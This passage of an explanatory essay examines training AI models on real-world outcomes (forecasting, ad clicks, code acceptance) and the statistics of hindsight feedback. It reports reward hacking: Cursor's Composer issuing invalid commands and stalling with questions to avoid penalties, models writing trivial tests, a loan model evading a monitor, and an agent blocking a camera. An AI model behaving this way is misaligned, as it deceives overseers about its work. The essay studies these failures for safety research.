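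The tests for real software have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change existing software and hidden tests decide whether they succeeded. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details missing from the task description. Others check so little that an incomplete change passes. This was the problem that the reviewing engineers picked most often for 9.4% of all tasks. Programmers originally wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

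OpenAI was auditing a benchmark, where faulty tests mislead people about a finished model. Tests with these faults would do more damage as a reward, because the model would learn to write incomplete code. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a review of 296 AI-written code changes by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. The maintainers came from three projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They judged that roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests should not go into the project, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

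METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Many of the rejected changes had problems that tests rarely cover, such as untidy code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the software, and some did not fix the reported problem. The models, from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. The maintainers judged the code more broadly than the tests did, but their decisions were hypothetical, and nobody put these changes into use and recorded what went wrong.

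### Scoring forecasts by what happened

Forecasting lets a developer base rewards on real-world events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) started with a large collection of dated news articles. They chose a cutoff date and had an automated system write a yes-or-no question that later news would settle. The model in training received only material from before that date, reasoned about it, and gave a probability. All the events took place after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorized them.

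The reward is the log score,

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the question is whether a city council will cap rents by March 1, and the model says 80%. If the cap passes, the reward is $\log 0.8$, or −0.22. If it fails, the reward is $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. Answering 50% earns −0.69 either way. A reward model learns from the same formula with the sign reversed, except that a rater's choice takes the place of the event.

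A forecaster can't raise its average log score by stating more confidence than the evidence supports. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% earns −0.61 on average, while 90% earns −0.76 and 50% earns −0.69. Human raters, however, may give a higher score for a confident tone alone.

For each question, the model produced four separate forecasts, and training reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored above the group's average. If the forecasts were 90%, 70%, 60% and 40% and the event happened, their scores would be −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92. The average would be −0.47, so training would reinforce the reasoning behind the first two and discourage the reasoning behind the others.

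Some versions of this algorithm also divide by the spread of the group's scores, a step that Turtel and colleagues left out. *AlphaBet* (2026), a later project on forecasting agents, cites a finding that this step can make a model overconfident when outcomes depend partly on chance.

They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 examples. They tested it on 500 more questions from the same system and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

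| Test questions and measure | Qwen3-32B before training | Qwen3-32B after training | Qwen3-235B, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Metaculus, calibration error | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
| Generated questions, Brier score | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| Generated questions, calibration error | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

Before training, the model did barely better on the Metaculus questions than a forecaster who always said 50%. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. The improvement on human-written questions is the more convincing result, because the model could not have achieved it just by learning patterns specific to the system that generated its training questions.

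The events came days or weeks after the cutoff dates, but all had happened before training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models on questions about future events. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gives a model questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and makes its forecasts. At 8:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

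Waiting makes it impossible for the answer to leak into the model's search results. The model in *Future-as-Label* did not search at all. As a compromise, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, letting it search for evidence but filtering out anything published after each question's cutoff. The trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. With only 265 questions, that gap is too small to show which is the better forecaster, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

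### Who decides what happened

Turtel and colleagues used a separate language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, as the resolver, which read news from after the cutoff date and decided whether the event had occurred. The resolver never saw the forecasts and did not change during training, so the forecaster could not influence it. The researchers conclude that its mistakes add noise but that the forecaster cannot exploit them.

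If the resolver's mistakes follow a pattern, they can still bias the forecaster. For example, if the resolver tends to answer "no" whenever it finds no report of an event, the forecaster will learn to give low probabilities to events that newspapers rarely cover. The researchers also discarded questions that the resolver could not settle with high confidence, so the remaining questions favor events with clear press coverage. They did not report how often the resolver was wrong.

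*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rate of a more elaborate resolver. Three AI agents built on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and the resolver used a fourth, built on Claude Opus 4.5, when they disagreed. An expert resolved 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes each, and found four errors. The resolver had answered two questions wrongly and answered two others that it should have thrown out because the necessary data did not exist. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

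The Gemini agents on their own would not have discarded any questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

A few wrong records can matter under the log score. Turtel and colleagues capped forecasts at 99.9%, so a model that gives an event this probability loses 6.9 points if the event happens but the resolver records that it didn't. If the resolver reverses 2% of outcomes at random, a forecast of 98% gets the best average score for an event that is certain to happen. The model then learns to predict the resolver's records, which differ slightly from what happened.

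*FutureWorld* leaves less room for interpretation. It uses a separate program for each source to fetch the published figure and match it to the question. If the source has published nothing usable, the system drops the question. This method works for figures such as temperatures, but not for questions such as whether a landlord kept a deposit unfairly.

### Forecasting an event and advising someone about it

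A model trained on forecasts learns from real events rather than from judgments of how its answers are worded. But this method covers only one of the four meanings of ground truth, fact, because the event shows whether the forecast was accurate. It doesn't cover consequence, because nobody in these projects acted on the forecasts.

A forecast does not normally change the event it predicts. The temperature in Dallas will be the same whatever the model predicts, so a single reading can score all four of its forecasts. One exception is a widely read prediction that a bank will fail, which may start a run on the bank.

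Advice is meant to change what its reader does. If the assistant tells the tenant to move out and she does, the developer can observe the result but not what would have happened if she had first asked for a written agreement. Training on forecasts also does not determine what the assistant will recommend. It may correctly predict that landlords in her city return deposits only six times in ten and still tell her to leave at once, because its reward depended only on its forecasts.

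Forecasting could still help her indirectly. *RLHS* needs a simulator that predicts the consequences of advice, and a model trained on thousands of real deposit disputes would probably do this better than one trained only on text about them. The developer would still have to collect the disputes, which few landlords publish.

### Clicks on advertisements

Companies automatically record some consequences of AI outputs, in very large numbers, because their business depends on them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such records to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text.

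Advertisers on Facebook had often tested several texts with the same picture and target audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers labeled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. Thousands of readers had in effect rated each text by clicking or not clicking, without being asked for their opinion. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used it to train AdLlama, with a penalty for long texts.

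During training, no Facebook user saw the texts that AdLlama wrote. Its rewards were predictions from a reward model that had learned from clicks on earlier advertisements. Researchers measured real clicks on texts it had written only afterward, in a ten-week trial in 2024 that randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to either AdLlama or an older model that imitated selected advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The trial is good evidence that the method raised clicks, although advertisers chose which suggestions to publish and could edit them first.

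Jiang and colleagues state in a footnote that the usual goal is purchases, but that they used clicks because purchases are too rare. Suppose that of 10,000 people who see an advertisement, 310 click and 10 buy. By chance alone, the number of clicks would typically vary by about 18, or 6%, and the number of purchases by about 3, or 32%. A developer comparing two texts would therefore need far more views to tell which one sells more than to tell which one gets more clicks.

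Clicks and purchases can move in opposite directions. An advertisement for apartments that promises "No deposit!" might attract many readers who leave as soon as they see that the offer requires a two-year lease. The click rate would rise, but the landlord would sign no more tenants. Even a signed lease would measure only what the landlord wanted, because neither Facebook's log nor the landlord's accounts show whether the tenant is glad of it a year later.

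### Code that people accept and keep

Coding tools can record what users do with each suggestion. At Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes training a model that predicts a programmer's next change. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

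$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

Cursor releases a new version, collects users' responses and begins the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users' acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but with fewer interruptions, which is a smaller benefit than the 28% increase might suggest.

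When a programmer presses Tab to accept a code suggestion, the recorded event is also a judgment. She has read a few lines of code and expects them to work, but she hasn't run them yet, so her keypress is foresight feedback, like a rater's label. She knows her project better than a rater would, but the reward still depends on her opinion.

Acceptance also depends on how much a suggestion attempts. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to also track how many accepted characters remain in the code. A new model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of the reinforcement learning led to overly long suggestions padded with comments, until GitHub added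 a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Code that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than code a programmer has just accepted, because the programmer may have run it since and deleted what failed. Cursor uses this kind of evidence to train Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous model, the new model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

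Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often the right response to an unclear request, but here the model was doing it to avoid penalties for bad code. Cursor's engineers noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward. The simplified reward for suggestions deliberately gave 0 for making no suggestion, because programmers don't want poor ones, but a similar way to avoid penalties was a flaw in the reward for a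 model that has to complete a task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. A programmer deletes code that crashes, but she may keep code with a security flaw for years because nothing visible goes wrong. Most feedback reaches Composer within an hour, which is long enough to learn whether code runs but usually too short to learn whether it is safe or easy to maintain.

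### From more code to software that people use

The shortcut would matter less if accepted code reliably led to useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

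| What the researchers counted | After adopting AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A developer who rewarded a coding model for lines of code would therefore see an enormous improvement, while one who counted releases would see a modest one. The researchers also found that the number of new apps across four app stores had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

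Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from row to row mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, so writing code faster creates a backlog. New apps may also need time to attract users. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so the decline doesn't show that the extra code was bad. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the effect may reflect a busy period. However, the researchers matched people on their earlier activity and found no such effect for coding tools without AI.

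The study also did not train a model on any of these counts. It is relevant here because a developer could use the event in each row as a reward. The events closest to the model's output are the quickest to collect. Customer use is closer to the purpose of the software, but it comes months later and depends on many people's work.

### Training for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what models learn when they compete for buyers, voters and readers. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, an audience of 20 compared two versions, and the model learned to imitate the one most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

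GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all 20 audience members, each with a different personality. A "sale" in this study therefore means that the model picked one pitch over another, not that a person bought anything. The votes and engagement were simulated in the same way.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the trained models' texts for harmful content. The table gives the share of texts GPT-4o flagged before training and after training with the second method.

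| Type of content | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

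Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. The other model's rate in the same row fell by more than a quarter. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's summary also pairs some gains in approval with increases in harm from a different model or training method. The results support the claim that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but they give little basis for predicting by how much.

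For example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The simulated customers saw the competing pitches but not the description, so they could reward the appealing detail without being able to tell that the model had invented it. They were in the same position as the customers in *RLHS* who judged the shop before learning what they had bought.

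El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by a trained model and one by the original model. People said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the simulated audience did capture something about what persuades people. But these participants didn't buy or handle the products either, so they couldn't check claims such as what the case was made of.

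## Why one outcome does not show which answer was better

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to get her deposit back. She sends the formal letter it recommends, and the developer later learns that her landlord paid within 30 days. A label usually compares two answers, but the developer knows the outcome of only one. If the assistant had told her to phone the landlord instead, he might have paid just as promptly, or not at all.

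Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation, in which person $i$ has an outcome $Y_i(1)$ under one course of action and $Y_i(0)$ under the other. The effect on that person is the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody can observe because only one of the two outcomes happens. The other is the counterfactual. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem because people can use one event to score any number of forecasts.

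### How often luck favors the worse answer

Call the letter answer A and the phone call answer B. Suppose A gets the deposit back for 60% of tenants and B for 55%. A developer finds two similar tenants, gives one answer to each, and labels the answer with the better result as preferred. If the two results are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Result | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
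| A succeeds, B fails | 0.60 × 0.45 | 27% |
| B succeeds, A fails | 0.55 × 0.40 | 22% |
| Both succeed | 0.60 × 0.55 | 33% |
| Both fail | 0.40 × 0.45 | 18% |

In 51% of pairs, the answers tie, so the developer gets no label. In the remaining 49%, the worse answer is labeled as better 45% of the time, even though every record is accurate.

With enough tenants, the better answer will usually come out ahead. The usual standard is a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power) and reports a difference between equally good answers only 5% of the time. The number of people needed for each answer is

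$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With only 100 tenants per answer, B would come out ahead about one time in five. A gap of 10 points, 60% against 50%, would take about 385 people per answer.

These figures assume that everyone follows the advice. In the UK trial of personal advice, about three quarters of people did. At that rate, the gap between A and B shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and the developer needs about 2,700 people per answer.

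More data doesn't help if the label records which outcome was better but not by how much. Suppose advice to withhold the last month's rent leaves 95 tenants in 100 better off by $100 and costs the other five $5,000 each in court. On average, a tenant loses $155. But the advice has a better outcome than an answer that changes nothing in 95 comparisons out of 100, so a reward model trained on the labels would score it much higher. A developer could avoid this by using the dollar amount as the reward, but would still need enough cases to include the rare losses.

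### Which outcomes reach the developer

People choose which advice to follow, and their reasons for choosing may also affect the result. Suppose the assistant offers both answers, and tenants with hostile landlords mostly write while those with friendly landlords mostly phone. If half of all landlords are hostile, the rates below are consistent with the overall figures of 60% and 55%.

| | Success, friendly landlord | Success, hostile landlord | Share of its users with hostile landlords | Success rate in the records |
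|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the letter | 80% | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| B, the phone call | 75% | 35% | 30% | 63% |

A is 5 points better with either kind of landlord, but B is 11 points ahead in the records. The comparison is confounded because the landlord's character affects both the tenant's choice and the result. A developer who knew which landlords were hostile could compare A and B separately for each kind of landlord, but tenants may not mention whether theirs is hostile.

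Statistical adjustment often fails to remove confounding. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many advertisements listeners heard, and researchers used the results to check methods that rely only on ordinary records. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

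Some outcomes also never reach the developer. Suppose the assistant gives A and B to similar tenants but learns the result only if they return to the chat. Half of those who lost their deposit come back for help, compared with 10% of those who recovered it. A's success rate is then 23% among the tenants who report, although it is 60% among all tenants who received A. Now suppose B ends by asking the tenant to say how the call went, and 20% of its successful tenants report instead of 10%. B's apparent success rate is 33%, so it looks better than A only because of its last sentence. Training on these reports would favor answers that prompt more successful tenants to report back, regardless of the quality of the advice.

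### Effects that come late or build up

Some effects can't be traced to a single answer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Each of the AI's answers could have been correct and useful, so an evaluator would have had no reason to mark any of them down.

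*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is about effects that grow or only appear as people keep using a chatbot. For example, remarks about depressive thoughts may indicate a serious risk if they recur over many weeks, even though a single remark may mean little. Subtle persuasion across several sessions is also harder to detect than manipulation within one.

Such effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviors, as in Anthropic's survey of well-being. Denton and colleagues add that the evidence usually comes after a model has been developed and rarely influences its training objectives or data.

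A result can also change direction over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped applying some of its quality rules when ranking posts for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A developer who used activity at one month as the reward would have trained the system to show more clickbait.

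### What randomization and pooling recover

A developer can remove the confounding by tossing a coin to decide which answer each tenant gets. Hostile landlords will then be about equally common in both groups, and so will every other influence, including those nobody recorded. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates the average effect of giving tenants one answer rather than the other.

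This works only if the developer learns the outcome for nearly everyone in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people drop out of long trials, that volunteers may differ from other users, and that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are reading. The answer one tenant gets also must not affect another tenant's result. If forty tenants in the same building send the same letter, the landlord may respond differently than he would to a single letter.

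Randomization shows the average difference between A and B, but not which tenants did better because of A. Success rates of 60% and 55% could mean that A works for every tenant B works for, plus another 5%. They could also mean that 45% of tenants would succeed only with A and 40% only with B. An experiment that gives each tenant one answer can't distinguish these cases without more information. In the second case, if the assistant were trained to recommend A to everyone, the 40% of tenants who needed B would not succeed.

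Most developers won't find 3,060 tenants with the same question, so they have to pool different cases. They could count every answer that recommends a written demand as A, whatever the lease says. This assumes that written demands have roughly the same effect in all those cases, or at least that the average effect is what matters. A reward model also pools cases, by applying what it learned from one conversation to similar ones.

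Developers can also randomly assign users to different versions of a model. Sigerson and colleagues report that online platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and they suggest that changes to a chatbot's model or system prompt pose a similar problem. Such an experiment can show which version to release, but not which of the versions' millions of answers made the difference.

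### Early indicators

Waiting three months for each result is slow, so a developer might use something that happens sooner, such as whether the landlord confirms in writing within two weeks that he owes the deposit. Athey and colleagues' surrogate index combines several early indicators into one prediction of the final outcome:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the final outcome, $S$ the early indicators and $X$ what the developer knew about the person beforehand. The developer estimates $\mu$ from old records that contain both the indicators and the final outcomes. Then, in a new experiment, the developer measures only the indicators, calculates the index for each person, and compares the group averages.

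Suppose old records show that landlords who confirm within two weeks return the deposit 80% of the time, and the others 40%. In a new randomized experiment, 50% of landlords confirm after A and 37.5% after B. The index is then 60% for A (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%) and 55% for B (0.375 × 80% + 0.625 × 40%). If the old rates are known precisely, the developer needs only about 240 people per answer to detect the difference in confirmations, and can do so in two weeks instead of three months.

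The method rests on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, nothing that affects the results also affects who gets which answer, once the developer allows for $X$. Randomization ensures this.
- Surrogacy: once the developer knows the early indicators and $X$, knowing which answer the person received adds nothing to the prediction of the final outcome.
- Comparability: the relation between indicators and outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

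Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose A gets its extra confirmations by threatening the landlord, and landlords who confirm under threat pay only 60% of the time. A's true success rate is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%, so A is 5 points worse than B while the index shows it 5 points better. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Athey and colleagues note that nobody can test the assumption without data that record the answer, the indicators and the final outcome for the same people.

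The indicators can mislead even if the advice affects the outcome only through them. Honest landlords may be more likely both to confirm and to pay, so getting a dishonest landlord to confirm might not make payment much more likely. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how a hidden influence of this kind, affecting both the indicator and the outcome, makes the index overestimate long-term effects. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose corrections, which require further assumptions.

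The index has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment in California. They hid the long-term results from one location and used three others to learn how early employment relates to later employment. With six quarters of data, they could estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than direct measurement gave. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), index-based estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by directly maximizing revenue in the first months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

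*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching, the index identified 79% by one count and 65% by another. Overall agreement can be high just because most changes have no clear effect and both methods find none.

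Sigerson and colleagues base their conclusions on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and pricing. Flattery in a chatbot seems closest to content quality, since it can please people at first and serve them badly later, so it may also be an exception. They also concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment.

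These businesses want to predict outcomes such as revenue or whether a customer stays, which don't show whether an assistant's advice served its users' interests.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

A developer can show outcomes to evaluators, as *RLHS* does with simulated outcomes, instead of calculating a reward from them. In principle, the evaluators could then allow for luck. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people do allow for it.

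In one experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students saw the case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with the man's death. They rated the decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had known the same facts in both. Across all matched cases, the gap was 0.70. Seven of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings after good outcomes.

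Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the decision maker had extra information. Students judged a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option he didn't choose also affected ratings. When a man took the $200, students rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Showing evaluators the counterfactual would therefore not remove the bias.

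In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original study. Most participants thought outcomes should count. The 44 who said outcomes should not count still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, against 0.96 after a failure). Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we don't know whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

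The effect may not apply to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related finding that chance outcomes affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision is.

Outcome bias is less damaging in training than in a malpractice trial, where a single verdict decides the case. If evaluators add one point to any answer that succeeded, then over many cases A's average rating rises by 0.60 points and B's by 0.55, which favors the better answer. As long as the developer gives the answers to similar people and records the outcomes evenly, the bias mainly makes individual labels noisy. Collecting more labels reduces this noise, but it did not correct the raters' mistaken belief about landlords.

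Baron and Hershey accept that judging by outcomes can be reasonable. Their participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome. A judge who knows less than the decision maker can learn from the outcome, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. For example, if an evaluator doesn't understand an AI model's legal argument, a lost deposit gives her some reason to suspect a fault in it.

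Psychologists later disagreed about what such research shows. According to Lipshitz's *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Hershey and Baron had criticized studies of judgment by outcomes for not showing that it was a bias. Lipshitz replied that researchers can study how people use outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

### Judging the plan instead

Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of a model's work, so an evaluator can mark down a faulty argument even if its final answer matches the answer key. In the tenant's case, she could check whether the assistant read the whole lease, found the amendment, and considered what to do if the landlord refused. She could do this on the day the question was asked, and luck would not affect her label.

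An evaluator who judges an answer step by step could be wrong about which steps help, or approve a false step because it sounds confident. Some step-by-step labels do come from outcomes, because a program can score a step by continuing from it and checking how the task ends.

Google DeepMind's MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) goes further by limiting what an agent can learn from later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers don't want. Suppose an agent handles the tenant's dispute and earns a reward if the deposit comes back. It could offer the landlord a separate $400 "cleaning fee" and then collect the full deposit. The bank record would show the deposit was returned, so the agent would earn its reward even though the tenant had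 lost $400.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the offer with the reward that follows it. MONA instead trains each action $a_i$, taken in situation $s_i$, to maximize only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later. The overseer gives this estimate without observing what the action led to. The cleaning fee would then earn approval only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

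Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code.
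- A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" decision. With ordinary training, the model evaded a monitor by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. With MONA, it scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.
- An agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it did not.

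In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. A frozen model finished the task after each rewrite, and its decision determined the approval. The hidden use of nationality returned. They cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback and contrast their approach with *RLHS*.

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, which developers would probably have to approximate with a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the camera task. In the original project's data for one training algorithm, hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA and perfect approval. Heath's best version with learned approval also showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original,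 so the result is weak evidence of how well learned approval could work with full training.

MONA also doesn't prevent a model from misleading its overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and the false claim about an 8K television in *RLHS* is another. MONA and RLHS therefore address largely different problems. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an overseer can't approve a brilliant plan she doesn't understand. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

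### Where each kind of judgment is stronger

Judging the plan is better than judging the outcome when the evaluator understands the steps and the outcome measure is easy to cheat. It is also better when failures are rare and severe. A housing lawyer can reject the advice to withhold rent after reading it once, while a developer who relied on outcomes would have to wait for some tenants to lose $5,000.

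Hindsight is better when evaluators have mistaken beliefs or can't follow the model's reasoning. It works best when results arrive quickly, in large numbers and for nearly everyone, and come from a record the model can't influence. Whether a program crashes on a user's files comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike whether a tenant is glad she moved.

Developers can use past outcomes to correct evaluators' beliefs, then ask them to judge a plan without knowing how its case ended. This can work because correcting a belief may take far fewer outcomes than comparing two answers. Suppose evaluators think landlords return 90% of deposits and the true rate is 60%. In a representative sample of 20 past cases, they would expect about 18 returned deposits and find about 12, which would usually reveal the mistake. The developer could show them the rate from the sample before they judge the plan.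 Baron and Hershey also consider it proper to learn about probabilities from past outcomes.

The past cases should come from tenants the agent did not advise. Otherwise, cases in which it offered a cleaning fee would count as returned deposits, and evaluators would judge new plans by a success rate that the agent had inflated.
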